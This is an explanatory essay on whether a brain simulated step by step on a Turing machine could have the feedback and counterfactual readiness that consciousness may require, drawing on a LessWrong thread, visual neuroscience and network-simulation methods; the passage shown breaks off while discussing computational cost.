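# Could a brain simulated on a Turing machine support the counterfactual feedback that consciousness may require?

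## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether a computer could be conscious by simulating a brain. "Conscious" here means phenomenally conscious, which a thing is if there is something it is like to be that thing. A sensor in a vending machine may detect coffee, but a person who drinks the coffee experiences its taste. Philosophers who think a computer could be conscious in this way usually rely on computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whether it is done with neurons, silicon or beads on wires.

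Some people who reject that answer point to the brain's organisation. They think a brain is conscious because a great many of its pathways act back on one another quickly, including pathways that are idle but would respond if the input were different. If so, a machine that works one step at a time could compute everything a brain does without being conscious, because nothing inside it has that organisation.

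The dispute matters a good deal to anyone who hopes for mind uploading, the transfer of a person from a brain to a computer. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two routes: replacing the brain's parts over time, or scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. After a scan, what the computer runs is a simulation. A blog essay, *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, has a plain definition of the term: a simulation takes a model in some initial configuration and changes the model's state by applying rules over and over. ImperialViolet's *Why you should believe John* (2007) applies the idea to a person. At a given moment the brain is in some state, and an update function takes that state, together with input such as vision, and yields the next state along with outputs such as movement. In symbols,

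(next state, output) = F(state, input),

and running the simulation means working out F again and again.

### Simone on paper

The argument about feedback comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and its errors. The thread is under a post titled "Consciousness of simulations & uploads: a reductio". LessWrong Wiki's *2010 Articles* lists the post under the pseudonym simplicio, between the open threads for August and September 2010. Until about ten hours before the post, simplicio had thought that a simulated person would of course be conscious.

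The post imagines an arbitrarily powerful computer that simulates the brain of a woman, Simone, atom by atom if necessary. Nothing in principle prevents this, because Simone obeys the laws of physics, and the simulated Simone behaves just as the biological one would. If asked through her simulated hearing whether she has the feeling of consciousness that she had in her body, she will almost certainly say yes. But the computer produces that answer by operating on zeroes and ones, and a person could carry out the same operations by hand with a calculator, many pencils and an enormous amount of time. The Simone simulated on paper would also say yes, to which simplicio responds, "I'm sorry, but I just don't believe her."

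The argument is a reductio. If the computer's Simone is conscious, then the paper Simone is too, since the two differ only in what does the calculations. But the paper Simone is not conscious, so the computer's Simone is not conscious either, and Simplicio was wrong about uploads.

The post also argues that people make this mistake because they tend to picture a simulated brain as impulses running along neurons, where cause and effect are easy to see. The computer actually performs a long series of logical operations, which have no physical relation to the atoms or neurons they represent. For simplicio, the simulation resembles Simone about as much as a shadow resembles the person who casts it. Someone who knows sign language could make their shadow claim to be conscious, but nobody would take that as evidence that it was. The digits are also about Simone only because somebody interprets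 them that way, and under another interpretation they might be a five-day weather forecast. Simplicio's guess was that consciousness needs a certain physical pattern of energy flow, and one commenter reasonably asked whether anyone could even begin to say what that pattern was.

Simplicio later took back much of this in two notes. In the first, simplicio concedes that the post looks like a rehash of the Chinese room, John Searle's 1980 thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible answers in Chinese by following rules for shuffling Chinese symbols. In the second, simplicio concedes that it may have been a mistake to see what functionalism implies about what exists, find it too weird to be true, and stop there. Simplicio called this an argument from incredulity, which seems right, because the post supports the step about the paper Simone only with disbelief.

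This kind of disbelief depends on how the scenario is described. One commenter suggested speeding up the paper simulation until a person outside could hold a conversation with it. At that speed, the clerk would live billions of subjective years for every simulated nanosecond and would be invisible to an onlooker, who would see streams of paper splitting and joining too fast to follow. A reply to *The pen and paper argument*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the same thought experiment, reverses the intuition. The person replying imagines that the paper simulation is all that has ever existed of you, and finds it much stranger to say that you were never conscious, with all your thoughts and remarks there in the world, than to accept that paper might be enough for consciousness.

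Another commenter on simplicio's post thought the doubt about paper might be right, but for a reason that doesn't apply to computers. A high voltage on a wire reliably makes a set of logic gates carry the signal through a vast number of steps. Squiggles on a page don't reliably make the person with the pencil continue, because that person can get bored and leave. On this account, what matters is how reliably each step causes the next. Unlike a feeling of disbelief, this is a claim about causes that can be argued for or against.

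### The reply about feedback

Another commenter in the thread effectively proposed a candidate for the missing physical pattern. The proposal uses several technical terms, most of which can be explained with the example of a heated room.

A dynamical system is a set of variables with a rule for how they change together over time. A room with a heater and a thermostat is a simple example. Its variables are the temperature and whether the heater is on. The room also contains feedback, meaning that each part affects something that in turn affects it. The heater warms the air until the thermostat shuts the heater off, and the air then cools until the heater starts again. A row of falling dominoes has no feedback, because the last domino doesn't affect the first.

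On one mild evening, the heater never comes on, but it would have if someone had opened a window. The claim about the window is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had things gone differently. For that evening, the wire from the thermostat to the heater is a counterfactual channel, a causal pathway that carries no signal on the actual run but would carry one if the input were different.

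A clerk could work out on paper, minute by minute, what happens in the room over the whole evening. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised version of that clerk. It has an unlimited tape of squares and a fixed table of rules. At each step, it reads the symbol on one square, and the table determines which symbol to write there, whether to move left or right, and which rule to apply next. The standard view is that, given enough time, it can carry out any step-by-step procedure that a computer can. A machine that performs one elementary operation at a time is called a serial machine, and the Turing machine is the simplest case.

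The reply alludes to an earlier comment in the thread, which described an electronic brain that runs for a while on some input while a log records every change in every neuron. An engineer then builds a second brain whose neurons ignore their inputs and go through the logged states. Chalmers calls this a "wind-up" system. It is a recording rather than a simulation, because it would go through the same states whatever input it received, and the commenter assumed that computationalists would not count it as conscious.

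The reply goes further. The commenter hypothesizes that the brain is a dynamical system that needs rapid feedback among a wide variety of counterfactual channels, and infers that even simplicio's simulation would fall short. Besides lacking time, the simulator would have to be ready to mimic all the behaviour that different inputs would have produced, "in the same temporal order". The commenter is sure that "linear" methods of calculation (which seems to mean step-by-step methods, and has nothing to do with linear equations) break down somewhere along the way, but does not say where or why.

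The reply relies on an analogy in which a simulation is to a real mind as the wind-up system is to a simulation, because it "supports much fewer degrees of freedom", or fewer independent ways of varying. If the wind-up brain has lost something essential, the analogy suggests that the simulation has already lost some of the same thing.

The commenter thinks consciousness requires the right kind of hardware, probably with something closer to the brain's many-sided processing than an ordinary computer has, but does not conclude that only living tissue can be conscious. Another commenter in the thread took a similar position. That commenter had no doubt that people will one day simulate a nervous system with all its functions, including consciousness, but strongly doubted that a general-purpose computer will do it by step-by-step calculation. The first reason given was that the brain is massively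 parallel and has complex feedback. *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, an opinion piece in The New York Times, counts the familiar contrast that "brains are parallel, but computers are serial" among the weak arguments against treating the brain as a computer, while granting that many parts of the brain take part in virtually everything a person does.

### The premises

Neither commenter set the reasoning out in steps. In steps, it comes to this:

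1. Consciousness requires rapid feedback among a great many pathways.
2. Consciousness requires readiness to respond to inputs that do not occur. The counterfactual channels have to be there even while nothing passes along them.
3. The feedback and the readiness must come in the right order and at the right time.
4. A serial machine cannot supply them.

It follows that no serial machine is conscious, however exactly it simulates a brain. This conclusion does not rule out consciousness in parallel hardware or in a computer of some unusual design.

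Premise 1 is a claim about brains, so evidence from neuroscience bears on it. Premise 2 is stranger, since it makes a person's experience now depend partly on what their brain would do in circumstances that never arise, but it has supporters. Conscious Entities' *A new light on computation* (2012), a blog post on the philosophy of mind, reports a proposal that a computation must have "counterfactual sensitivity" for consciousness to occur. As with the wind-up brain, the reason is that without some such condition, it is hard to say why a mere replay should not be conscious too.

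Premise 3 combines requirements about order and speed, and a process can meet the first without meeting the second. The condition "in the same temporal order" requires only the order, so a clerk who took a thousand years to work through one second of Simone's life could satisfy it. The speed requirement comes from the word "rapid". Some researchers do consider real time essential. SciTechDaily's *The Brain's Strange Way of Computing Could Explain Consciousness* reports their view that brains compute "in physical time", through ion flows, continuous fields and the coupling of local oscillations. They maintain that these processes are the brain's basic computational operations and that a digital procedure does not share them. They also deny that they are restricting consciousness to carbon-based life.

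Premise 4 is ambiguous, and a large part of the dispute depends on which way one takes it.

On a computational reading, a serial machine cannot compute what the brain does. The reply's guess that the number of calculations is "probably beyond" what such a machine can manage points toward this reading. If the guess is right, the simulated Simone will sooner or later give an answer that the biological Simone would not have given, or fail to answer at all, and a sufficiently patient observer could detect the difference. Whether a serial machine has any such limit is a question for the theory of computation, and it can be studied without a theory of consciousness.

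On the physical reading, the serial machine computes everything correctly but lacks the physical organisation that consciousness requires. The reply also suggests this reading when it states that Turing machines can supposedly represent any algorithm but cannot support the necessary channels and feedback loops. On this reading, Simone gives every answer that the original would give, including "yes" to the question about consciousness, so no transcript of her answers could reveal that anything was missing.

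The heated room shows why somebody might believe this, since the clerk's column of temperatures may be exactly right without making the paper any warmer. A functionalist will answer that consciousness is more like addition than warmth, because a simulated sum is a real sum. Some cases fall in between. A ball-and-disk integrator, an old mechanical device, finds the area under a curve by letting a ball roll on a turning disk. A person moving pebbles can get the same number by a very different process. The pebbles would be enough if consciousness depends only on the number, but they may not be if it depends on the process.

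Conscious Entities (2014) defends a version of the physical reading, though not the kind of dependence on the brain's physical nature that Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose proposes. The blogger thinks it quite likely that a simulation would have to incorporate the causal relationships in cognitive processes, and sees reasons to doubt that computer simulations ever reproduce them intact. In a brain, event A causes event B directly, whereas in an ordinary computer the number that represents A sits in memory until the processor fetches it, applies a rule and stores another number to represent B. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a physical system's irreducible power to affect itself, leads to a similar worry through a more mathematical argument.

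One can easily hold the physical reading without accepting the reply's analogy. A contributor to *Time panpsychism and substrate independence*, another LessWrong discussion, lists what is lost at each step away from the brain. Moving from a physical system to a computational simulation "loses the physics". Moving from there to a simulation of the behaviour alone loses the counterfactual possibilities. The contributor thinks that either loss could affect consciousness. But on this list the counterfactual possibilities survive the first step, whereas according to the reply they begin to disappear there. If the list is right, the simulation and the wind-up brain lack different things, not different amounts of the same thing. The simulation lacks the brain's physics, and the wind-up brain lacks the ability to respond to anything new.

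On the physical reading, "feedback" and "channels" must also mean physical feedback and physical channels in premises 1 and 2, or the argument uses the words in two senses. This makes premise 1 harder to establish than it looks. In a living brain, the pattern of computation and the physical wiring always occur together, so an experiment that disrupts feedback disrupts both, and a loss of consciousness afterwards doesn't show which of the two was necessary for consciousness.

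## Evidence that consciousness needs feedback in the brain

Most of the evidence for Premise 1, that consciousness requires rapid feedback among a great many pathways, comes from experiments on vision. An experimenter can show somebody a picture for a few hundredths of a second, record their brain activity, and then ask whether they saw it.

### The forward sweep and the feedback

*Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* (Tapia and Beck, 2014) reports that a signal from the eye takes 55 to 70 milliseconds to reach the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head, where visual information enters the cortex. From there it passes to areas that respond to shapes, movement and faces, and then toward the front of the brain. The neuroscientists Victor Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema compared 48 studies of how soon each area responds. They found that this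 first wave, which they called the fast feedforward sweep, reaches most of the cortex within about 150 milliseconds (*Measuring unconscious cognition*). The cells at each stage have only about 10 milliseconds to pass the signal on, which is roughly the gap between one spike of a neuron and the next. That leaves almost no time for signals from other cortical cells to come back and change what a cell passes on.

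Feedback, which neuroscientists also call recurrence, comes after the forward sweep. Later areas send signals back to V1, and cells within an area affect their neighbours. Some researchers attribute activity in the first 100 milliseconds to the forward sweep and look for feedback after that. Tapia and Beck treat this boundary as rough, because exchanges between neighbours can start earlier and the timing varies with the picture.

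Lamme has often studied vision with a display that shows a square patch of slanted lines on a background of lines that slant the other way. According to *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, V1 neurons in awake monkeys responded to the slant of the lines about 40 milliseconds after the display appeared. The same neurons responded to the edges of the square about 40 milliseconds later, and to the square as a figure that stood out from its background after another 40 milliseconds. In monkeys without the visual areas next to V1, the neurons still responded to lines and edges but no longer distinguished figure from background, so that last response seems to depend on feedback from those areas to V1.

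*Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (Lamme, 2020) uses findings like these to support recurrent processing theory. On this theory, the forward sweep picks out features and even sorts things into categories without any experience. Experience comes when feedback joins the features into an organised whole. A cell can signal that a face is there, but somebody who sees the face sees its colour, shape, depth and movement as belonging to one thing.

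The theory also explains blindsight, in which people with damage to V1 deny seeing things that they can identify or locate better than chance. *The nature of blindsight* describes pathways from the eye that bypass V1, and in macaques 20 to 30 percent of the cells in neighbouring visual areas still respond after the loss of V1. Those areas may be enough for a good guess, but they have no working V1 to send feedback to.

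*A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* sets out the strongest form of the theory, in which a system is conscious if and only if it feeds information back from later stages of processing to earlier ones. Taken literally, this might make even the heated room conscious. Tapia and Beck think visual awareness needs feedback, but they reject the idea that any set of neurons wired in loops would have such awareness. Premise 1 requires only that there is no consciousness without feedback, which is much easier to believe.

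### Interrupting the feedback

If consciousness needs feedback, stopping the feedback while sparing the forward sweep should keep a person from consciously seeing a picture. Backward masking seems to do this. The experimenter briefly shows a target image and then a second image, the mask, and people often report seeing only the mask.

In one version of masking, the mask surrounds the target without overlapping it. This mask works best when it arrives about 50 milliseconds after the target, and hardly works at all when it comes much sooner. If the two images were simply blurring together in the eye, the mask would work best with no delay, so it probably interferes with something that happens after the forward sweep.

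Recordings of brain activity fit that explanation. *Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion* describes an experiment in which a mask weakened the figure signal in monkeys' V1 but left the response to slanted lines intact. The monkeys looked at the figure to show they had found it, and their success depended more on the figure signal than on the response to the lines. *Object Substitution Masking in Schizophrenia* summarises a study in people by Fahrenfort and colleagues, who recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG). Activity before 110 milliseconds was strong whether or not a mask followed, but activity at the back of the head between 110 and 140 milliseconds appeared only when the target was unmasked.

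In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) used masking to study how feedback affects the brain's response. They showed 24 photographs of everyday objects to 31 people during EEG and to 27 people in a brain scanner. A mask followed each photograph after either 17 milliseconds, which should disrupt feedback, or 600 milliseconds, which should leave time for it. They then trained a program to identify from brain activity which object a person was looking at.

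The program could do this from about 70 milliseconds onward with either mask. With the late mask, it did better between 110 and 560 milliseconds. A program trained on one kind of trial did much worse on the other kind from about 120 milliseconds, so feedback had both strengthened the activity and changed its pattern. Feedback also made the patterns last longer.

But the participants still did well at the task. They chose the right answer about 79 percent of the time with the early mask and about 88 percent with the late one, while guessing would give 50 percent. So people can often identify an object with just the forward sweep and whatever feedback survives an early mask. This doesn't refute Lamme, because blindsight shows that people can identify an object without experiencing it.

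Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) is a more direct way to interfere. A coil against the scalp produces a brief magnetic pulse, which sets off electrical activity in the cortex underneath. A pulse over the back of the head about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears often stops people from seeing the picture. The signal from the eye takes about 60 milliseconds to reach the cortex there, so the pulse arrives about 40 milliseconds after the signal, which is close to the most effective delay for a mask.

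In another experiment that Tapia and Beck describe, researchers stimulated V5, an area involved in seeing motion, and people saw moving spots of light without being shown a picture. A second pulse over early visual cortex 5 to 45 milliseconds later made the motion much harder to see, with the greatest effect at 25 milliseconds. Because the activity began in V5, a later pulse nearer the start of the visual pathway should matter only if V5 had sent signals back there. This seems to be the best single piece of evidence that a particular feedback connection matters to a particular experience.

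The experiments with pulses at 100 milliseconds are harder to interpret because the pulse probably damages the forward signal too. A target hidden by a mask still speeds up a person's response to a similar image, an effect known as priming, which suggests that the forward sweep has survived. The few studies that hid the target with a magnetic pulse instead found that priming was weaker or absent.

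Allen, Viola and colleagues (2020), in *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness*, tried to separate the effects of the forward sweep from those of feedback. Fifty people each completed 1,920 trials, half of which contained an arrow in visual noise. They said whether they had seen the arrow, whether they had seen anything, and which way the arrow pointed, guessing if necessary. On stimulated trials, a pulse came 110 milliseconds after the image, either alone or paired with another pulse. The other pulse came at 30 or 70 milliseconds to target the forward sweep, or at 150 or 190 milliseconds to target the feedback.

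Early pulses impaired conscious seeing more than late pulses did, the opposite of what one would expect on Lamme's account. Allen and colleagues scored conscious detection as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and had set the brightness so that people would score about 0.5. Early pulses lowered the score by 0.06 more than late pulses. Early pulses also seemed to make people slightly worse at guessing the direction of arrows they said they hadn't seen, though the evidence for that was weaker. In an unplanned analysis, late pulses had more effect on how willing people were to say "yes". The researchers suggest that early processing may be broadly perceptual, while later feedback may have more to do with the decision to report.

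This result complicates a strict division between an unconscious forward sweep and conscious feedback, but it doesn't show that people can see without feedback. Feedback depends on the forward sweep, so an early pulse disrupts both. The pulse at 110 milliseconds may also have disrupted so much of the feedback that a later pulse had little left to disrupt.

### Losing consciousness altogether

Masks and pulses remove one picture from a person's experience, whereas anaesthesia removes all of it. Ku, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Preferential Inhibition of Frontal-to-Parietal Feedback Connectivity*, recorded EEG from 18 surgical patients before, during and after anaesthesia with propofol or sevoflurane. They estimated how strongly activity at the front of the brain and activity in the parietal region, further back, influenced each other. Anaesthesia reduced the front-to-back influence, which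 they counted as feedback, more than the back-to-front influence. Lamme reports a similar effect on a smaller scale in monkeys. Under anaesthesia, V1 still responded to the lines in his display, but the figure signal was gone.

*Fronto-Parietal Connectivity Is a Non-Static Phenomenon with Characteristic Changes during Unconsciousness* cites several more studies in which feedback fell but forward connections did not. Its own results show that connectivity also changes from moment to moment within a single state, so an average over several minutes can hide much of this variation.

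Other findings fit this pattern less well. *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface* describes recordings from inside the cortex in which propofol disrupted signals in both directions and the coordination between them. *Paradoxical markers of conscious levels* reports on three patients with disorders of consciousness after brain injury, in whom propofol could make feedback more dominant and brain activity more complex. The sample was small and nobody knew how conscious the patients were to begin with, but a drug that reliably causes unconsciousness by suppressing feedback shouldn't have these effects.

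A related problem is that a signal associated with seeing in waking life can evidently occur without conscious experience. When each eye receives a different image, a person usually sees one at a time, and researchers originally linked the accompanying changes in early visual areas to conscious perception. But *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* reports that one image still suppressed the response to the other in recordings of 127 cells from five anaesthetised mice.

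### The brain's response to a push

All the measurements so far concern what the brain was doing at the time. To calculate the perturbational complexity index (PCI), researchers instead stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is.

*Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes how the index is calculated. EEG electrodes record brain activity for 300 milliseconds after the pulse. A program works out which parts of the cortex responded at each moment and stores the results in a large table of ones and zeros. It then compresses the table, much as a computer compresses a file, and the index is the compressed length, adjusted for scale.

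If the response stays near the coil and dies away, the table is mostly zeros and compresses well. If the whole cortex does the same thing at once, the table is repetitive and also compresses well. A high score requires a response that spreads widely and takes different forms in different places. Pure noise would score highest, and *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* notes that people who are awake score between noise and the responses that compress well.

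The usual threshold is 0.31. Lower values occur in non-REM sleep, anaesthesia, coma and the vegetative state, in which patients are awake but show no sign of awareness. *Evaluating the Effect* gives ranges of 0.19 to 0.31 for patients in the vegetative state and 0.32 to 0.49 for those in a minimally conscious state, who show small or inconsistent signs of awareness.

*Revolutionizing treatment for disorders of consciousness* cites a study of 38 minimally conscious and 43 unresponsive patients, in which the index detected 94 percent of the minimally conscious patients. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports a repeat with 24 different patients. Eleven of the 12 minimally conscious patients (92 percent) scored above the threshold. Of the 11 unresponsive patients, seven scored below it and four above.

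Those four may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the index may have been wrong about them. There is no independent way to check, so it is much easier to say how often the index recognises consciousness than how often it correctly finds none. Doctors also want such a test because they have no other way to check. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* points out that a direct pulse to the cortex doesn't require the patient to see, hear, move or follow an instruction.

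Philosophers call this kind of push an intervention, which means setting one part of a system to a chosen state from outside and seeing what follows. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* explains that a push can reveal properties that do not show up in a brain's spontaneous activity. The index bears on premise 2 as well as premise 1 because it measures how the brain would respond if disturbed, which is a good guide to whether a person is conscious.

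The pulse activates the pathways that respond to it, so the response doesn't show that experience depends on idle pathways. A brain that can respond in a complex way usually also has complex activity, and experience could depend on either. Separating the two would require a brain whose capacity to respond changes while its activity stays the same, as in philosophers' thought experiments about silent neurons.

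The forward sweep crosses most of the cortex in about 150 milliseconds, so a response that keeps changing for 300 milliseconds probably includes feedback, but the index doesn't measure how much.

### Theories that put consciousness elsewhere

Local feedback in the visual cortex has a smaller role in several leading theories. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of information when the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it across many areas, especially the prefrontal cortex. That broadcast depends on connections across the brain, but feedback within the visual areas could just be preparation for it. According to higher-order theories, a visual state is conscious when another state in the brain represents it. A forward pathway could perhaps produce that second state without feedback.

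Lamme objects that neither theory explains why seeing is unified. He cites an experiment on an illusory triangle, in which people see edges that aren't there. A mask removed the brain signals that go with the illusion, but the signals remained when people missed the triangle because their attention was elsewhere. Lamme concludes that the inattentive people's visual processing was complete and that only attention and report were missing. The theories disagree about whether those people experienced the triangle, and Lamme himself describes the debate as a stalemate.

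*V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* argues that visual experience doesn't need feedback to V1 at all. On this account, experience reflects forward processing in one layer of V1, feedback reflects thinking about what one sees, and Lamme and those who agree with him have confused being visible with being detectable. The paper acknowledges that comparable theories all require feedback, but its distinction is fair, since almost every masking experiment relies on people detecting something and reporting it.

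*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) is the largest direct test of rival theories so far. It tested the workspace theory against integrated information theory (IIT), which places consciousness mainly toward the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and what would count as failure, and researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants saw clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with a scanner in 120 participants, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in 34 patients with epilepsy.

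| Theory | What the theory predicted | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | Activity at the back of the cortex lasts as long as the picture | Supported, though only 25 of 657 electrodes there tracked the duration |
| IIT | Areas at the back stay synchronised throughout the experience | Failed: the synchrony was brief |
| Workspace theory | The prefrontal cortex carries what the person sees | Partly supported: it carried the category, but not the identity, and orientation appeared only weakly in one kind of recording |
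| Workspace theory | The prefrontal cortex responds in a burst when the picture appears and again when it goes | Failed: none of 655 electrodes showed the predicted pattern |

The failure of IIT's prediction about synchrony bears most directly on premise 1. If experience consisted of a continuous exchange between visual areas, one might expect signs of that exchange for as long as the person was looking. But only 12 of the electrodes were in V1 and its neighbour V2, and synchrony is an indirect sign of feedback. The participants also saw all the pictures clearly, so the experiment couldn't compare seen pictures with unseen ones. Although it could provide evidence against a theory of how feedback sustains an experience, it couldn't show that people can have an experience without feedback.

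*Beyond Cortical Signatures* draws a lesson about the measurements, partly because other theories share some of the tested predictions. For instance, a failed prediction about the prefrontal cortex also counts against those higher-order theories on which that area supplies what we see. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan the next test, which will use monkeys and mice. Animal studies can supply the single-neuron recordings that the human study lacked.

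### What feedback might be doing

The evidence indicates that feedback in the brain normally accompanies the experience of seeing something, and that it usually weakens or becomes disorganised when people lose consciousness. There are exceptions, and nearly every method is disputed, but masking, stimulation and anaesthesia studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

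The argument against serial machines also requires feedback to be part of what consciousness is, so that anything without feedback is unconscious. Feedback might instead enable consciousness, as blood flow does. A person whose cortex gets no blood soon stops seeing, but seeing doesn't consist of blood flow, and a machine could do without blood flow. Similarly, feedback might be how a brain reaches the state needed for consciousness, and something else might reach that state without feedback.

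Feedback might also matter to memory and report. If a masked picture causes a brief experience that leaves no memory, the person will sincerely say half a second later that they saw nothing, just as they would if there had been no experience. Xie and colleagues' finding that feedback makes patterns of activity last longer fits this possibility well, as does the effect of late pulses on people's willingness to say "yes". Tapia and Beck give a reason to doubt that feedback is enough for awareness. Features of pictures that people never see can go on combining for hundreds of milliseconds, presumably because feedback maintains them.

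Even if feedback is part of consciousness, that feedback could be physical or computational. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging whether AI systems are conscious, puts computation and a system's own causal structure at separate levels of description and sorts theories by which level is critical in each. Experiments on brains can't show which level matters, because they disrupt both at once.

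An accurate simulation would give the same results. A simulated pulse over Simone's simulated V5 would make her report moving spots, and a second pulse over her early visual cortex would make the motion harder to see. Her complexity index, calculated from simulated EEG, would be as high as the original's. These results wouldn't settle whether she was conscious. The predictions also assume that a machine taking one step at a time can reproduce a network whose parts all affect one another.

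## How a serial machine simulates a network with feedback

On the computational reading of premise 4, a serial machine cannot compute what a brain does. Someone might believe this because they think step-by-step calculation breaks feedback, or that a brain involves more calculations than such a machine could ever finish. Both ideas are easiest to test on a network whose units have only a few possible states and all update together at regular intervals. Real neurons vary more smoothly, but a serial machine that couldn't simulate even this simple network would have little chance of simulating a brain.

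### A loop with two units

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, use a circuit that is small enough to check by hand. It has two units, x and y, and an input, u, each of which is either 0 or 1. At every tick,

next x = y

next y = x XOR u

XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. Unit x always copies y. Unit y copies x when the input is 0 and takes the opposite value when the input is 1. Each unit depends on the other's value one tick earlier, so the circuit contains feedback.

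Suppose the input stays at 1 and both units start at 0, written (0,0) with x first. At the first tick, x copies y and stays at 0, while y takes the opposite of x and becomes 1. The circuit then goes from (0,1) to (1,1), to (1,0) and back to (0,0), and the cycle repeats every four ticks.

In the circuit, both units change at the same moment. A serial machine has to calculate one of them first.

### When the order of calculation matters

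The obvious serial method is to store one number for each unit and update the units in turn, writing the new x over the old one before computing y. From (0,0) this correctly gives (0,1). In the next round, x changes from 0 to 1 before the machine computes y. The correct y depends on the old x, which was 0, but the machine has only the new x, so it sets y to 0 when the circuit would have set it to 1.

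From there the simulation alternates between (0,1) and (1,0) and never reaches (1,1). Calculating y first also fails, but in a different way.

| Tick | Circuit | Overwriting, x first | Overwriting, y first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| 1 | (0,1) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
| 2 | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,0) |
| 3 | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
| 4 | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,0) |

The machine has lost the feedback between the units. If it calculates x first, the new x is the old y, so the rule for y becomes "next y = y XOR u". The old value of x drops out of the rule, so x no longer affects anything. The machine is accurately simulating a different circuit, in which y affects itself and x follows y. This also happens in larger networks. *Turning block-sequential automata networks into smaller parallel networks with isomorphic limit dynamics* (2023) describes a procedure for converting any network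 whose units change in a fixed order into one that behaves identically when its units all change together.

So the LessWrong commenter who was sure that "linear" methods break down somewhere was right about the overwriting method. An onlooker might not notice the error immediately, because when x is updated first, the method still gives the correct next state whenever x and y are equal, which is half of the possible cases.

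Changing the rules doesn't help unless the machine also gets extra storage. *On the cost of simulating a parallel Boolean automata network* (Bridoux, Guillon and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two units that exchange their values, as the two-unit circuit does when its input is 0. Whichever unit changes first loses its old value, so the other can no longer copy it. With one extra storage location, the machine can save x's value, copy y's value into x, and then compute y's new value from the saved one.

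Bridoux and colleagues point out that n spare places are always enough for a network of n units. They prove that the worst case needs between n/2 and 2n/3 + 2, and conjecture that n/2 is enough.

### Keeping the old values

The simplest method uses all n spare places. The machine keeps two tables, each with an entry for every unit, and works as follows:

1. Write the starting value of every unit in table A.
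2. Take the first unit. Read from table A the values that this unit depends on, apply the unit's rule to them and the current input, and write the result in table B.
3. Do the same for every other unit, one at a time, without changing anything in table A.
4. Swap the tables, so that B becomes the table of old values and the machine can write over A.
5. Go back to step 2 for the next tick.

For the two-unit circuit at (0,1) with an input of 1, the machine reads y = 1 from table A and writes x = 1 in table B. Table A still has the old value x = 0, so the machine writes y = 1 in table B. The new state is (1,1), as in the circuit, and the states at the remaining ticks also match.

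We can prove that the method works for any network of this kind. Let F again be the update function, this time giving only the next state. Table A doesn't change while the machine fills table B, so the machine calculates every unit from the same old state. When it finishes, table B contains F(state, input). So if table A matched the network before the round, table B matches it afterwards. The machine's current table matches the network at the start, so it also matches after any number of ticks.

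This proof shows that the simulated states match the network's for every starting state and every sequence of inputs. The machine could calculate the units in a different order each time without changing the result. The two-unit circuit has eight combinations of x, y and u, and the procedure gives the correct result for all eight, including those that never occur on a particular run.

The simulation also preserves each unit's influence on the others. As in the circuit, the next value of y depends on the last value of x, and vice versa. Kanai and Ma describe a machine with one register, or storage place, for each unit, which calculates both new values from the old ones. They point out that forcing a register to a chosen value has the same later effects as forcing the corresponding unit. They leave aside whether such a circuit would be conscious, and claim their formal results only for deterministic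 systems that have finitely many states and change in discrete steps. Random noise is only a small obstacle to the procedure, though, because the machine can treat each random number as another input.

The largest brain simulations divide the work among thousands of processors, but they still have to compute the steps in order. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, spread over 14,012 graphics processors. Every processor has to finish its part of a step before any of them can start the next, so the simulation runs only as fast as its slowest part. Without this wait, some neurons would respond to signals from the wrong step.

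Lu and colleagues also put a small test network inside the large one and ran an identical network separately on ordinary processors. Over one simulated second, the neurons in both networks fired at the same times to the millisecond, and their voltages differed by less than one part in 10,000. This suggests that the choice of machine makes hardly any difference to what the network does. It doesn't show that the model resembles a brain, because both computers ran the same model.

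Signals in the brain also take time to travel, and a simulator can handle this by holding each signal until it is due. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulates delays of 1 to 354 steps. The program often sends a signal to another processor early, when there is spare capacity, but the receiving neuron doesn't respond until the correct step. Events can therefore happen in a different order in the computer than in the model without any error in the result.

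If two signals reach the same neuron in the same step, two parts of a parallel computer may also try to change that neuron's stored value at once, and one change can overwrite the other. Feng and colleagues prevent this by letting only one part of the computer write to any given neuron. A serial machine doesn't have this problem because it makes only one change at a time.

### Whether there are too many calculations

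The other concern in the LessWrong reply was the number of calculations, partly because the machine would have to be ready for inputs that never arrive. If the machine had to work out every alternative in advance, there would be far too many to compute. Even if each of the brain's 86 billion neurons could only be on or off, the brain would have 2 to the power of 86 billion possible states.

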